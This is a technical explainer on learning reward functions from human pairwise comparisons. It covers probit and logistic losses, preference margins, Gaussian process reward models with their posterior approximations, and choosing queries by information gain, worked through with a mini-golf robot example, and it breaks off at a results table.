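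The loss remains convex in the rewards but is no longer convex in the weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the reward R = a × b × speed. Setting both weights to 1 or both to −1 gives the same reward function. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and every shot has a reward of 0. If the player's answers favour fast shots, the loss can be higher at this midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. Designers therefore use stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps based on a few answers at a time, and accept that the result can depend on the starting weights.

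Numerical problems also become more likely, because a network can assign very different rewards to two trajectories and be wrong. At z = −20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both φ(z) and Φ(z) to zero. Their ratio is then undefined, and a single undefined gradient can spoil every weight in the network. For very negative z, a program can instead use the approximation

ln Φ(z) ≈ −z²/2 − ln(|z|√(2π)).

At z = −20 this gives −203.91, and the exact value is −203.92. The gradient also needs a stable formula. For very negative z, h(z) is close to |z| + 1/|z|, which is 20.05 at z = −20.

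The last difficulty is setting the scale of the rewards. A network can multiply all its outputs by ten by changing its last layer, and the probability of each answer depends only on the ratio of R to σ, so designers usually fix σ at 1.

If the network is large enough to predict every training answer correctly, its outputs can keep growing even when σ is fixed, because larger outputs keep reducing the loss. The usual remedy is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that acts like a normal prior. With this penalty, the choice of σ matters again. For a linear reward, halving σ has the same effect as doubling the prior's standard deviation, because weights half as large then give the same probabilities. A designer who wants realistic probabilities can refit σ after training, using answers held out from the training data.

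### Using the strength of a preference

Some annotators also say how much better the chosen answer is. A program can use this information by requiring a minimum gap between the two rewards, called a margin. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the version that Meta used for its Llama 2 language model. It subtracts a margin m from the reward difference before applying the logistic loss:

ln(1 + e^(−(Δ − m))).

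Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". In one of its comparisons, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead multiplies the whole loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on the strength of the preference. The next table shows how hard a strong preference pushes the two rewards apart under each method.

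| Fitted reward difference | Ordinary logistic loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At first, adding a margin and multiplying the loss give gradients of about the same size. Once the difference in reward reaches 4, the gradient of the multiplied loss is close to zero, while the loss with a margin still has a clear gradient. A margin therefore sets a target for the difference, while multiplying mostly changes the weight of each answer.

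Both methods need someone to choose the numbers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a second kind of comparison, in which a judge sees two preferences and says which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then R(A) − R(B) should exceed R(C) − R(D). The training program uses its current estimate of the smaller difference as the margin for the larger one. It holds this margin constant during the update, because otherwise the update could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to a fixed range to keep training stable.

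They tested the idea with DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. The strength labels came from scores other language models had given the answers. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the trained model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest baseline at picking the better of two new answers. It even beat a method that used the score differences as margins. Pairing preferences at random gave lower accuracy but better generated text. When a language model judged which preference was stronger, only the generated text improved. People may judge strength less consistently than these models, but the experiments don't test this.

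A margin can also come from the model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that scores role-playing dialogue and can still generate text. It sets the margin by how much better the model predicts the chosen reply than the rejected one, and reports a 13% improvement in ranking over the ordinary logistic model. But this margin measures the model's confidence, not how strongly a person prefers the chosen reply.

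All of these methods build on the logistic loss. Replacing it with −ln Φ would penalize a badly missed margin more heavily, because the probit gradient does not level off. For comparisons between preferences, a probit model needs no margin. If the judge perceives each of the four rewards with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the noise in the difference between the two reward differences has standard deviation 2σ. The judge therefore calls the first preference stronger with probability Φ((Δ₁ − Δ₂)/(2σ)), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the first and second reward differences.

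Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and multipliers change the loss without modeling how people choose a label such as "slightly better". They use thresholds on a noisy reward difference, like the threshold for "about equal" answers described earlier, and learn these thresholds together with the rewards. Their version uses logistic noise, though they note that Φ would work too. They trained three language models on two sets of human ratings with seven levels and scored the results on two benchmarks. In the 12 comparisons, their main method beat margins nine times, tied once and lost twice. On new pairs, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

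They also report that when their model ranked two answers wrongly, the average gap between the rewards was 87% smaller than for an ordinary logistic model. This figure is hard to interpret because the two models' rewards may be on different scales, and the penalty on the thresholds tends to shrink their model's rewards. The number of wrong rankings doesn't depend on scale, and it was 35% lower for their model than for the logistic model (282 compared with 433).

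## Gaussian process reward models

A linear reward function can express only simple preferences. A neural network can express far more, but it usually needs many answers, and ordinary training returns a single reward function with no measure of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process prior suits cases where answers are scarce and preferences may be complicated. It treats the rewards of any finite set of trajectories as jointly normal. To specify the prior, a designer chooses an average reward for each trajectory, usually zero, and a kernel, a formula for the covariance between the rewards of any two trajectories.

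### How one answer informs other rewards

Chu and Ghahramani use the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−κ‖x − x′‖²/2).

Here x and x′ are the features of two trajectories, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The kernel equals 1 when the features are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate that depends on κ. Since every reward has a prior variance of 1, K is also the correlation between the two rewards. If K is 0.9, an answer that raises the estimate of one reward raises the estimate of the other almost as much.

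Suppose mini-golf shots differ only in angle, σ = 1, and κ = 0.01, so the rewards of shots 10° apart have a correlation of 0.61. A player answers two queries, preferring a straight shot to one 40° to the right and to one 40° to the left. The most probable rewards, which are the same for left and right, are as follows.

| Angle from straight | Correlation with the straight shot | Most probable reward |
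|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.61 |
| 10° | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 20° | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 30° | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| 40° | 0.00 | −0.31 |

The player never saw the shots at 10°, 20° and 30°, so the program infers their rewards from the three shots the player did compare. At the final fit, each answer pushes the chosen shot up by 0.307 and the rejected shot down by 0.307, so the straight shot has a net push of 0.614. To find the reward of any other shot, the program multiplies each compared shot's net push by its correlation with that other shot and adds the results. For the shot at 10°, this gives 0.61 × 0.614 − 0.01 × 0.307, or about 0.37.

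A linear reward, w times the angle, cannot represent this preference. One answer supports a negative w and the other supports a positive w equally strongly, so the best fit is w = 0, which makes all shots equally good. Repeating the same queries would not help. Bıyık and colleagues chose mini-golf partly because the best shot under a linear reward is always at the edge of the robot's range, so a target in the middle can never be the favourite. A designer could add features such as the distance to each target, but would then have to know where the targets are.

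The extra flexibility can slow learning when preferences are simple. Bıyık and colleagues simulated a car and a robot that knocks a falling capsule into a basket. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

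The fictional person in Benavoli's room-temperature example has three favourite temperatures. After 19 noisy comparisons, two of them wrong, the model's predictions left it unclear whether the person preferred 20° or 18°, which is unsurprising because no comparison had included 18°. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a probability close to 1 to the correct answer, 20°.

Gaussian process reward models rely on similar features implying similar rewards. If the kernel changes slowly with distance, the model will predict similar rewards for a shot that stops on a target and one that just misses, even though their true rewards differ.

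### Chu and Ghahramani's method

Let R now stand for the list of rewards of the n trajectories that appear in the queries, and let Σ be the n × n table of kernel values between them. The prior density of R is proportional to

exp(−½ RᵀΣ⁻¹R).

The expression RᵀΣ⁻¹R is large when similar trajectories have very different rewards. For two trajectories with a correlation of 0.9, the expression is about 1.05 if both rewards are 1, and 20 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The prior density of the second pair of rewards is about 13,000 times lower.

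The likelihood is the usual product of Φ(z) over the answers. To find the most probable rewards, the program minimises

S(R) = −(sum over answers of ln Φ(z)) + ½ RᵀΣ⁻¹R.

The first term of S is the probit loss from the previous section, and the second penalizes abrupt changes in reward, much as weight decay penalizes large weights. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and they minimize it with Newton's method.

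The most probable rewards are only a point estimate. To measure uncertainty as well, Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the non-normal posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Its covariance is (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the probit loss at the peak.

*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that the precision a comparison adds depends on the fitted rewards, whereas each noisy measurement in ordinary Gaussian process regression typically adds a fixed amount. An answer that agrees with a fitted z of 2 has a curvature of 0.11, while the opposite answer has a curvature of 0.89. Answers to which the model already gave high probability therefore do little to narrow the posterior.

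The program still needs values for σ and κ. It chooses the ones that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation, the evidence is

exp(−S) × |I + ΣΛ|^(−½),

with S and Λ evaluated at the peak. The first factor is larger when the rewards fit the answers well without abrupt changes. The second is smaller when the posterior is much narrower than the prior, so a very flexible prior has to fit much better to achieve the same evidence.

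Two answers to a single query are enough to show how the evidence depends on σ. The exact values below assume that the reward difference Δ has a prior variance of 2.

| σ | Evidence if the answers are "A", "A" | Evidence if the answers are "A", "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Consistent answers favour a small σ, and contradictory answers a large one. A single answer provides no information about σ, because its evidence is one half whatever σ is. Unlike the search for R, the search for σ and κ can have several local optima, so Chu and Ghahramani suggest starting from several points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. They also offer a kernel with a separate κ for each feature, which lets the search reduce the influence of irrelevant features.

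### Why uncertainty pulls predictions towards one half

To predict the answer to a new query, the program needs the posterior mean μ and variance v of the reward difference. The person chooses A if Δ plus the noise in the comparison is above zero. Under the approximation, Δ is normal with variance v, and the noise is normal with variance 2σ², so their sum is normal with variance 2σ² + v. The prediction is therefore

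P(A chosen) = Φ(μ/√(2σ² + v)).

The variance v is the sum of the variances of the two rewards minus twice their covariance. Uncertainty about the rewards has the same effect on the prediction as additional noise in the person's judgment. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the prediction is 76% if v is 0 (the difference in rewards is known exactly), 69% if v is 2, and 64% if v is 6. More answers can reduce v but not σ, so even unlimited data would not raise this prediction above 76% unless μ also changed.

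A prediction of 50% can mean either that the program has learned that two trajectories are equally good or that it has no information about either. In the first case v is small, and in the second it is large. A program that chooses its own queries can use v to tell these cases apart.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* argues for the probit over the Bradley–Terry model for this kind of work because Bradley–Terry methods mainly yield point estimates. But a designer can also combine a Gaussian process prior with a logistic likelihood, so the probit is preferable only for convenience. The logistic model has no equally simple formula for averaging over normal uncertainty, and, as Benavoli notes, its posterior has no analytical expression.

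### Tests on five data sets

Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with constraint classification, which turns each preference into two labelled examples for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. In five data sets designed for predicting numbers, they treated the item with the higher number as preferred. They repeated each experiment 20 times with new training pairs, testing on 20,000 pairs each time. The table gives the average percentage of wrong predictions.

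| Data set | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, one κ per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The Gaussian process with a single κ had the lower average error on all five data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on triazines, machine CPU and abalone. A separate κ for each feature clearly helped only on Boston housing. These results support the flexible prior and the automatic choice of κ. They provide little evidence about the model of human noise, because recorded numbers determined every preference, without human error.

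### One answer worked out by hand

The Laplace approximation is least accurate when the posterior is skewed, and a single answer is enough to skew it. Suppose σ = 1, the robot compares two very different shots whose rewards have independent priors with variance 1, and the player answers "A". Before the answer, the reward difference Δ has variance 2, so z = Δ/√2 has a standard normal prior.

Multiplying the prior density φ(z) by the likelihood Φ(z) and normalizing gives the posterior density 2φ(z)Φ(z). The posterior mean of z is the integral of 2zφ(z)Φ(z). Since the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), integration by parts turns this into the integral of 2φ(z)², which is 1/√π, or about 0.56. The exact posterior mean of Δ is √2 times this, or about 0.80.

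The Laplace approximation uses the posterior's peak instead. Setting the derivative of −z²/2 + ln Φ(z) to zero gives z = φ(z)/Φ(z). Solving this by trial and error gives z ≈ 0.506, so the Laplace mean of Δ is about 0.72.

The exact mean is higher because the posterior is skewed. The answer "A" makes negative values of Δ much less likely but hardly affects large positive ones, since the person would almost certainly have answered "A" for any of them. The density therefore falls more steeply to the left of its peak than to the right, which puts the mean above the peak. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce this shape.

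In this example the gap hardly affects the prediction. Before any answer, z has a standard normal prior, so the probability Φ(z) that the player chooses A is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After one "A", the exact average of this probability is two thirds (about 67%), and the Laplace approximation gives 65%. Using only the most probable rewards, which ignores the remaining uncertainty, would give 69%.

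The gap grows as similar answers accumulate. If the player chooses A ten times in a row, the exact mean of Δ is 2.24 and the Laplace mean is 2.07. The comparison with a better approximation shows that the gap also grows when the noise is small relative to the prior.

### More accurate posteriors

Expectation propagation also produces a normal distribution, but without relying on the peak. It replaces the Φ term for each answer with a bell-shaped curve. Then, for each answer in turn, it temporarily puts the true Φ term back, computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the curve so that the approximation matches them. It repeats this until the curves stop changing. With only one answer, the mean and variance are exact.

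| | Exact | Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Δ, σ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of Δ, σ = 1 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Probability that A is better, σ = 1 | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Mean of Δ, σ = 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation of Δ, σ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Probability that A is better, σ = 0.1 | 97% | 73% | 90% |

When σ = 0.1, the answer "A" rules out almost all negative values, and the posterior resembles the right half of a bell curve. Its peak is close to zero, far below its mean, so the Laplace approximation is badly wrong about both the size of the difference and which shot is better. Expectation propagation gets the mean and variance right but still gives B a 10% chance of being better, because its curve has to be symmetric.

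Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, found errors of this kind with larger data sets. In one example, they gave each method numerical measurements over part of a function's domain and 30 comparisons over the rest. The methods agreed in the part with measurements. In the part with only comparisons, the Laplace approximation estimated the function much too low and gave too narrow a range of plausible values, while expectation propagation gave too wide a range.

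Sampling avoids assuming that the posterior is symmetric. A general method such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can draw many reward functions from the posterior. Their averages approach the exact values as the number of draws grows, but drawing enough of them is slow.

There is also an exact formula. The product of the Φ terms is the probability that several normal errors all fall below certain limits, and multiplying this by a normal prior gives a known distribution, the unified skew-normal. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) applies this result to comparisons. The posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows lopsided distributions. To draw rewards from it, a program takes two steps:

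1. Draw the perceived reward differences behind all the answers from their joint prior, keeping only combinations in which every sign matches the person's answer.
2. Treat these differences as measurements and draw the rewards by ordinary Gaussian process regression.

This method uses the same missing data as Albert and Chib's sampler, but does not alternate between rewards and perceived differences. The draws from step 1 can be reused later to calculate the reward of a new trajectory. Discarding every combination with a wrong sign would be far too slow for many answers, so Benavoli and colleagues sample by moving around an ellipse, calculating in advance which parts of it have the right signs.

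Benavoli and colleagues timed five methods on yes-or-no classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was slowest and the Laplace approximation fastest. Above about 2,200 points, the skew Gaussian process was faster than expectation propagation and another general sampler. These results are relevant because a model of comparisons is equivalent to a classifier with a suitably transformed kernel. But the timings exclude the search for σ and κ, which is harder with the exact posterior because the evidence is a normal probability with as many dimensions as there are answers. They replace the evidence with a lower bound computed from random groups of 70 observations.

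Other papers are less positive about the computation involved. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) calls the exact posterior computationally intractable, and *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Hallucination Believer* says the approximations it requires are computationally demanding. Both statements are compatible with an exact formula, because getting numbers from the formula still requires sampling from the distribution or evaluating a high-dimensional integral.

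Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra computation depends on how the program uses the posterior. Benavoli and colleagues ran eight classification tasks in which a program chose 90 examples to label, one at a time. The exact posterior gave the best accuracy in every task and clearly beat expectation propagation in six. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy often did not improve, and the program tended to choose examples it had already labelled. Benavoli and colleagues were testing their own method, but misjudged uncertainty could plausibly explain the repeated choices.

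When a program needs a normal approximation, Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which Nickisch and Rasmussen recommended expectation propagation for classification unless its slightly longer running time was unacceptable. Bıyık and colleagues chose the faster Laplace approximation instead, because their robot had to update the model while a person waited for the next query.

### The cost of many trajectories

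Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate because fitting one to n trajectories requires factorising an n × n covariance matrix. This takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so doubling the number of trajectories multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four. With 10,000 trajectories, the matrix has 100 million entries.

In Chu and Ghahramani's method, n is the number of different trajectories, not the number of answers. They tested this on comparisons between 201 medical references, using 100 to 1,000 training pairs. The Gaussian process's running time hardly changed over this range, while the support vector machine's grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, which implies a 160-fold increase.

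A robot that shows two new trajectories in every query loses this advantage. N queries then involve 2N trajectories, so Bıyık and colleagues work with a 2N × 2N matrix. The computation is trivial for a few dozen queries but would be substantial for the thousands of comparisons used to train some neural reward models. The sampler for the exact skew Gaussian process instead works with a matrix that has one row per answer, so its computation increases even when the same trajectories are compared again.

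Sparse approximations reduce computation by summarising the reward function with its values at m representative points, called inducing points or pseudo-inputs. The program infers all other rewards from these values, so it mainly handles the covariances between the n trajectories and the m points. This takes time roughly proportional to nm². For 10,000 trajectories and 100 inducing points, nm² is 10,000 times smaller than n³.

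*Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2012) adapted this approach to the probit model for comparisons and reported both gains and pitfalls on one artificial and two real data sets. The approach can miss details of the reward function that fall between the inducing points. In mini-golf, for example, the fitted function could miss a small target far from every inducing point. More inducing points reduce this risk, but doubling m quadruples the time.

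Sparse methods still need good features. Bıyık and colleagues assume that a trajectory has only a few features, because their method needs much more computation in high dimensions. They consider it unrealistic to use the raw trajectory as the features.

### Fixing the reward at one point

Bıyık and colleagues build their convention for the level of R, a reward of zero at one arbitrary set of features, c, into the kernel:

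k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − c‖² − θ‖x′ − c‖²).

The first term is the Gaussian kernel with θ in place of κ/2. If x = c, the two terms cancel, so the reward at c has no variance and no covariance with any other reward. The prior variance of another trajectory's reward is 1 − exp(−2θd²), where d is its distance from c, so it rises from 0 at c towards 1 far away. Conditioning an ordinary Gaussian process on the reward at c being exactly zero gives the same prior.

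Unless the overall level of the reward is fixed, the posterior includes uncertainty about that level. This does not affect predicted answers, but it inflates the stated uncertainty of individual rewards and makes those figures harder to interpret.

Fixing the reward at c doesn't rule out any preferences, but it changes the prior slightly. The difference in reward between c and a distant trajectory has a variance of 1 under their kernel and 2 under the ordinary one. For two trajectories that are far from c and from each other, the variance is 2 under both kernels. Reward differences therefore tend to be smaller under the prior in comparisons that involve c, although enough answers will outweigh this.

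### Recent uses

Research from 2026 still uses much the same model. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* fits a probit Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) leaves extending its method to skew Gaussian processes for future work.

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines a person's comparisons with numerical measurements to learn controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands. A Gaussian process makes this straightforward because the learning algorithm can multiply the Φ terms for the comparisons by normal densities for the measurements. If some measurements record the reward itself, they also determine its level and scale, which comparisons alone don't determine.

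*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses the model to personalise vibration feedback with four adjustable settings. After each comparison, the user rates their confidence from 1 to 5, and the program assumes more noise when confidence is low. Suppose Δ has a prior variance of 2. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, one answer of "A" raises the mean of Δ to 1.06. If the standard deviation is 2, the same answer raises it only to 0.65. Adjusting the noise this way helps if users are more consistent when they are confident. A designer would have to check this, because Chambers and colleagues proved that confidence and consistency need not agree.

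*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) handles crashed experiments by adding virtual comparisons in which each crashed experiment loses to every successful one. The kernel then lowers the estimated reward of similar settings, so the program is less likely to try them. After 20 successful experiments, a crash counts as 20 lost comparisons, which lowers the reward far more than one answer from a person would. With the Laplace approximation, these comparisons require little extra computation because they add only one row to the covariance matrix, whereas the exact skew Gaussian process would need 20 more dimensions.

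## Choosing which trajectories to compare

An answer provides at most one bit of information, and many answers provide almost none because the program could already predict them or the person was guessing. A set of 1,000 recorded robot trajectories contains 499,500 pairs, but a person may have time to judge only a few dozen. Choosing informative pairs, a form of active learning, can therefore greatly reduce human effort. With a Gaussian process model, a program can choose these pairs using the posterior mean μ and variance v of each pair's reward difference.

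### What an answer is worth

If a program predicts "A" with probability p, its uncertainty about the answer is the binary entropy, in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.80 bits when p is 0.76 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rewards. The rest comes from noise in the person's judgment, and it would remain even if the program knew the reward function exactly. The expected information gain of a query is the total minus the part that would remain:

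information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the program knew R.

In the example from the first section, two reward functions are equally likely. The person chooses A 84% of the time under one and 16% of the time under the other. The predicted probability of A is therefore 50%, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Even if the right reward function were known, predictions of the answer would be wrong 16% of the time, which leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty. The answer therefore provides 0.37 bits of information about the reward function. If the person never made mistakes, it would provide a full bit.

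Information gain is also the average amount by which an answer reduces the entropy of the posterior over reward functions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the equivalence of the two definitions to make the calculation practical. The entropy of a distribution over functions is hard to compute, whereas the entropy of a choice between A and B can be computed from the formula above and the current posterior. The program also avoids computing a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query.

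### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Suppose a mini-golf robot has no data about two very different shots, as in the previous section's worked example. With σ = 1, μ = 0 and v = 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%, and their true probability of choosing A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of h(p) over that range is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, so the answer provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information on average.

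Suppose the robot has learned from many answers that the player likes two other shots almost equally, so that μ = 0 and v = 0.02. The prediction is again 50%. Knowing the exact rewards would hardly improve this prediction, because the player is close to guessing. The uncertainty about the answer would still be 0.995 bits, so the answer provides about 0.005 bits of information about the rewards, one sixtieth as much as the answer about the unfamiliar shots.

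| State of the program's knowledge | μ | v | Predicted chance of "A" | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if R were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data on either shot | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Shots almost certainly about equal | 0 | 0.02 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| A almost certainly better by about 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.001 |
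| A perhaps better, rewards very uncertain | 1 | 6 | 64% | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The query in the bottom row is the best of the four, even though its prediction is not 50%, because large uncertainty about the rewards matters more here than an evenly balanced prediction. When v is small, the information gain is roughly 0.72v times the Fisher information, so close pairs are the most informative only among pairs with similar v.

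Noisier answers also make every query less informative. For the two unfamiliar shots, an answer provides 0.90 bits of information if σ is 0.1 but only 0.05 bits if σ is 3.

A simpler strategy, maximum entropy sampling, picks the query whose answer is hardest to predict. It rates the unfamiliar shots and the equally good shots as equally useful, and it may keep asking about a tie because the answers never move the prediction far from 50%. Houlsby and colleagues found that this strategy did badly on an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes. On many real data sets it did as well as information gain, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise. People's comparisons of robot motions are probably noisier than those data.

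### The formula for the probit model

Bıyık and colleagues applied information gain to a probit model with a Gaussian process reward. They start from the normal approximation to the posterior, under which the reward difference Δ has mean μ and variance v. The prediction formula from the previous section then gives the uncertainty about the answer:

h(Φ(μ/√(2σ² + v))).

The uncertainty that would remain is harder to calculate. If the program knew Δ, the entropy of the answer would be h(Φ(Δ/(√2σ))), and the average of this expression over a normal distribution has no simple formula. Houlsby and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the entropy curve with a bell curve:

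h(Φ(x)) ≈ exp(−x²/(π ln 2)).

The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm of the left-hand side around x = 0 and keeping terms up to x². Its error never exceeds 0.003 bits.

Substituting x = Δ/(√2σ) turns the bell curve into exp(−Δ²/(2w)), where w = π ln 2 × σ², or about 2.18σ². This is a normal density with variance w, multiplied by √(2πw). Averaging one normal density over another gives a third whose variance is the sum of the two, so the remaining uncertainty is approximately

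√(w/(w + v)) × exp(−μ²/(2(w + v))).

The value of a query is therefore

G ≈ h(Φ(μ/√(2σ² + v))) − √(w/(w + v)) × exp(−μ²/(2(w + v))).

For the two unfamiliar shots, the square root is √(2.18/4.18) = 0.72, which matches the exact calculation.

The trivial query, which compares a trajectory with itself, has zero value under this formula. The two rewards are the same number, so their difference is certainly zero, and μ and v are both 0. The uncertainty about the answer is h(½) = 1, and the remaining uncertainty is √(w/w) × exp(0) = 1, so G = 0. This result doesn't depend on the approximations, because the person chooses each copy half the time under every reward function. Information gain can't be negative, so no query can have a lower value.

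The formula printed in both the 2020 paper and the 2023 journal version appears to mix the two conventions for σ by mistake. Its expression for the remaining uncertainty is correct if the noise in the whole comparison has standard deviation σ, but the rest of the formula uses √2σ. As printed, it gives about 0.24 bits to a pair whose rewards differ by exactly 2σ, even if the program already knows the difference and has nothing to learn. A robot using this version would overrate such pairs. The trivial query still has a value of zero.

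The normal approximation to the posterior can lose much more information than the bell curve does. On a data set of cancer cases, Houlsby and colleagues compared the query that each approximation selected with the best query, which they found by extensive sampling. The bell curve alone lost 0.2% of the available information. Expectation propagation lost about 7%, and the Laplace approximation, which Bıyık and colleagues use, lost about 40%. This was a single classification problem, so the loss for a robot could be quite different.

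### Volume removal

Many earlier robots chose queries by volume removal, including a 2017 system by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. The program starts with a prior whose total weight is 1 and multiplies each reward function's weight by the likelihood of the answer, without rescaling. The weight that disappears is the volume removed. After an "A" the remaining weight is p, the predicted probability of "A", so the answer removes 1 − p. After a "B" it removes p. The expected removal is

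p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of one half when p = 0.5.

Volume removal works well if the person never makes mistakes, because each answer then eliminates some reward functions completely, and the best query eliminates half of them. With noisy answers, it has the same weakness as maximum entropy sampling, because it depends only on p. The trivial query always has p = 0.5, so it achieves the maximum. But its answer halves the weight of every reward function, and rescaling then restores the prior exactly, so the answer provides no information.

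In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved this for queries with any number of options. Robots using volume removal still learned in practice, because their search algorithms usually stopped at a local optimum before finding a trivial query. Bıyık concludes in his thesis that the method works because of these local optima.

Even when the two trajectories differ, volume removal can select pairs that a person can't tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a plate-fetching robot that is learning how fast the user wants it to move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal could ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would halve the range, but nobody could reliably choose between such similar speeds.

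Suppose the user's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their favourite speed, and σ = 1. Asking the user to compare 4.9 m/s with 5.1 m/s yields only 0.009 bits of information, because they pick the better speed 56% of the time. Comparing 2.5 m/s with 7.5 m/s yields 0.81 bits. Volume removal gives both queries the same score, because the predicted probability of each answer is 50% in both cases.

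### Are informative questions easier to answer?

Information gain favours queries whose answers the program cannot predict but the person can give confidently. *Asking Easy Questions* tested whether people notice the difference, using a logistic response model and rewards that were weighted sums of features. Fifteen people answered queries about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve answered queries about a real Fetch robot. Each person saw 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them.

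People rated the information-gain queries as easier to answer in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, but this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The improvement did not require a separate term for ease. If the noise model describes the person well, it already accounts for how hard a question is to answer, so a designer doesn't have to give up information to make the questions easier.

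The same framework also gives a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns each query a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and must express it in bits so that the program can subtract it from the information gain. The program stops when the result is negative for every remaining query. Stopping then is optimal because answers tend to overlap, so a query cannot be expected to add more information later than it would now.

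Overlap between answers also justifies choosing queries one at a time. Planning a whole sequence in advance generally takes too much computation. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that, if the set of possible queries is finite and sampling errors are negligible, the step-by-step method gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence when it uses about three times as many queries.

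### Simulations and the mini-golf study

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their formula in the car and capsule simulations described earlier. In Driver, another car cuts in front of the robot's car, and four features describe each trajectory: distance to the other car, speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. In Tosser, the capsule task, the features are how far the capsule travels and how many times it flips. The robot could ask up to 200 queries. It chose each one by calculating the value of every pair in a set of random trajectories.

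In both simulations, choosing queries by information gain led to much faster learning than choosing them at random. The comparison used quadratic reward functions and five runs per task. Bıyık and colleagues selected a varied set of test trajectories because random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car creeping back and forth or a robot missing the capsule. They warn that a very large test set would consist mostly of dull trajectories and could make random queries look just as good.

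A program generated the answers by adding normal noise to the true rewards, so the learner's probit model matched the simulated people exactly. The results show the benefit of choosing queries when the noise model is correct, but they are not evidence that the probit model describes real people.

In the mini-golf study, ten people aged 19 to 28 each answered 50 queries in shuffled order. Fifteen were chosen by information gain with a Gaussian process, 15 were chosen by information gain with a linear reward, and 15 were random queries used to fit a Gaussian process. The other five were random queries reserved for testing. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward function, and the person rated each shot from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

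| Method | Correct predictions on test queries | Rating of the final shot |
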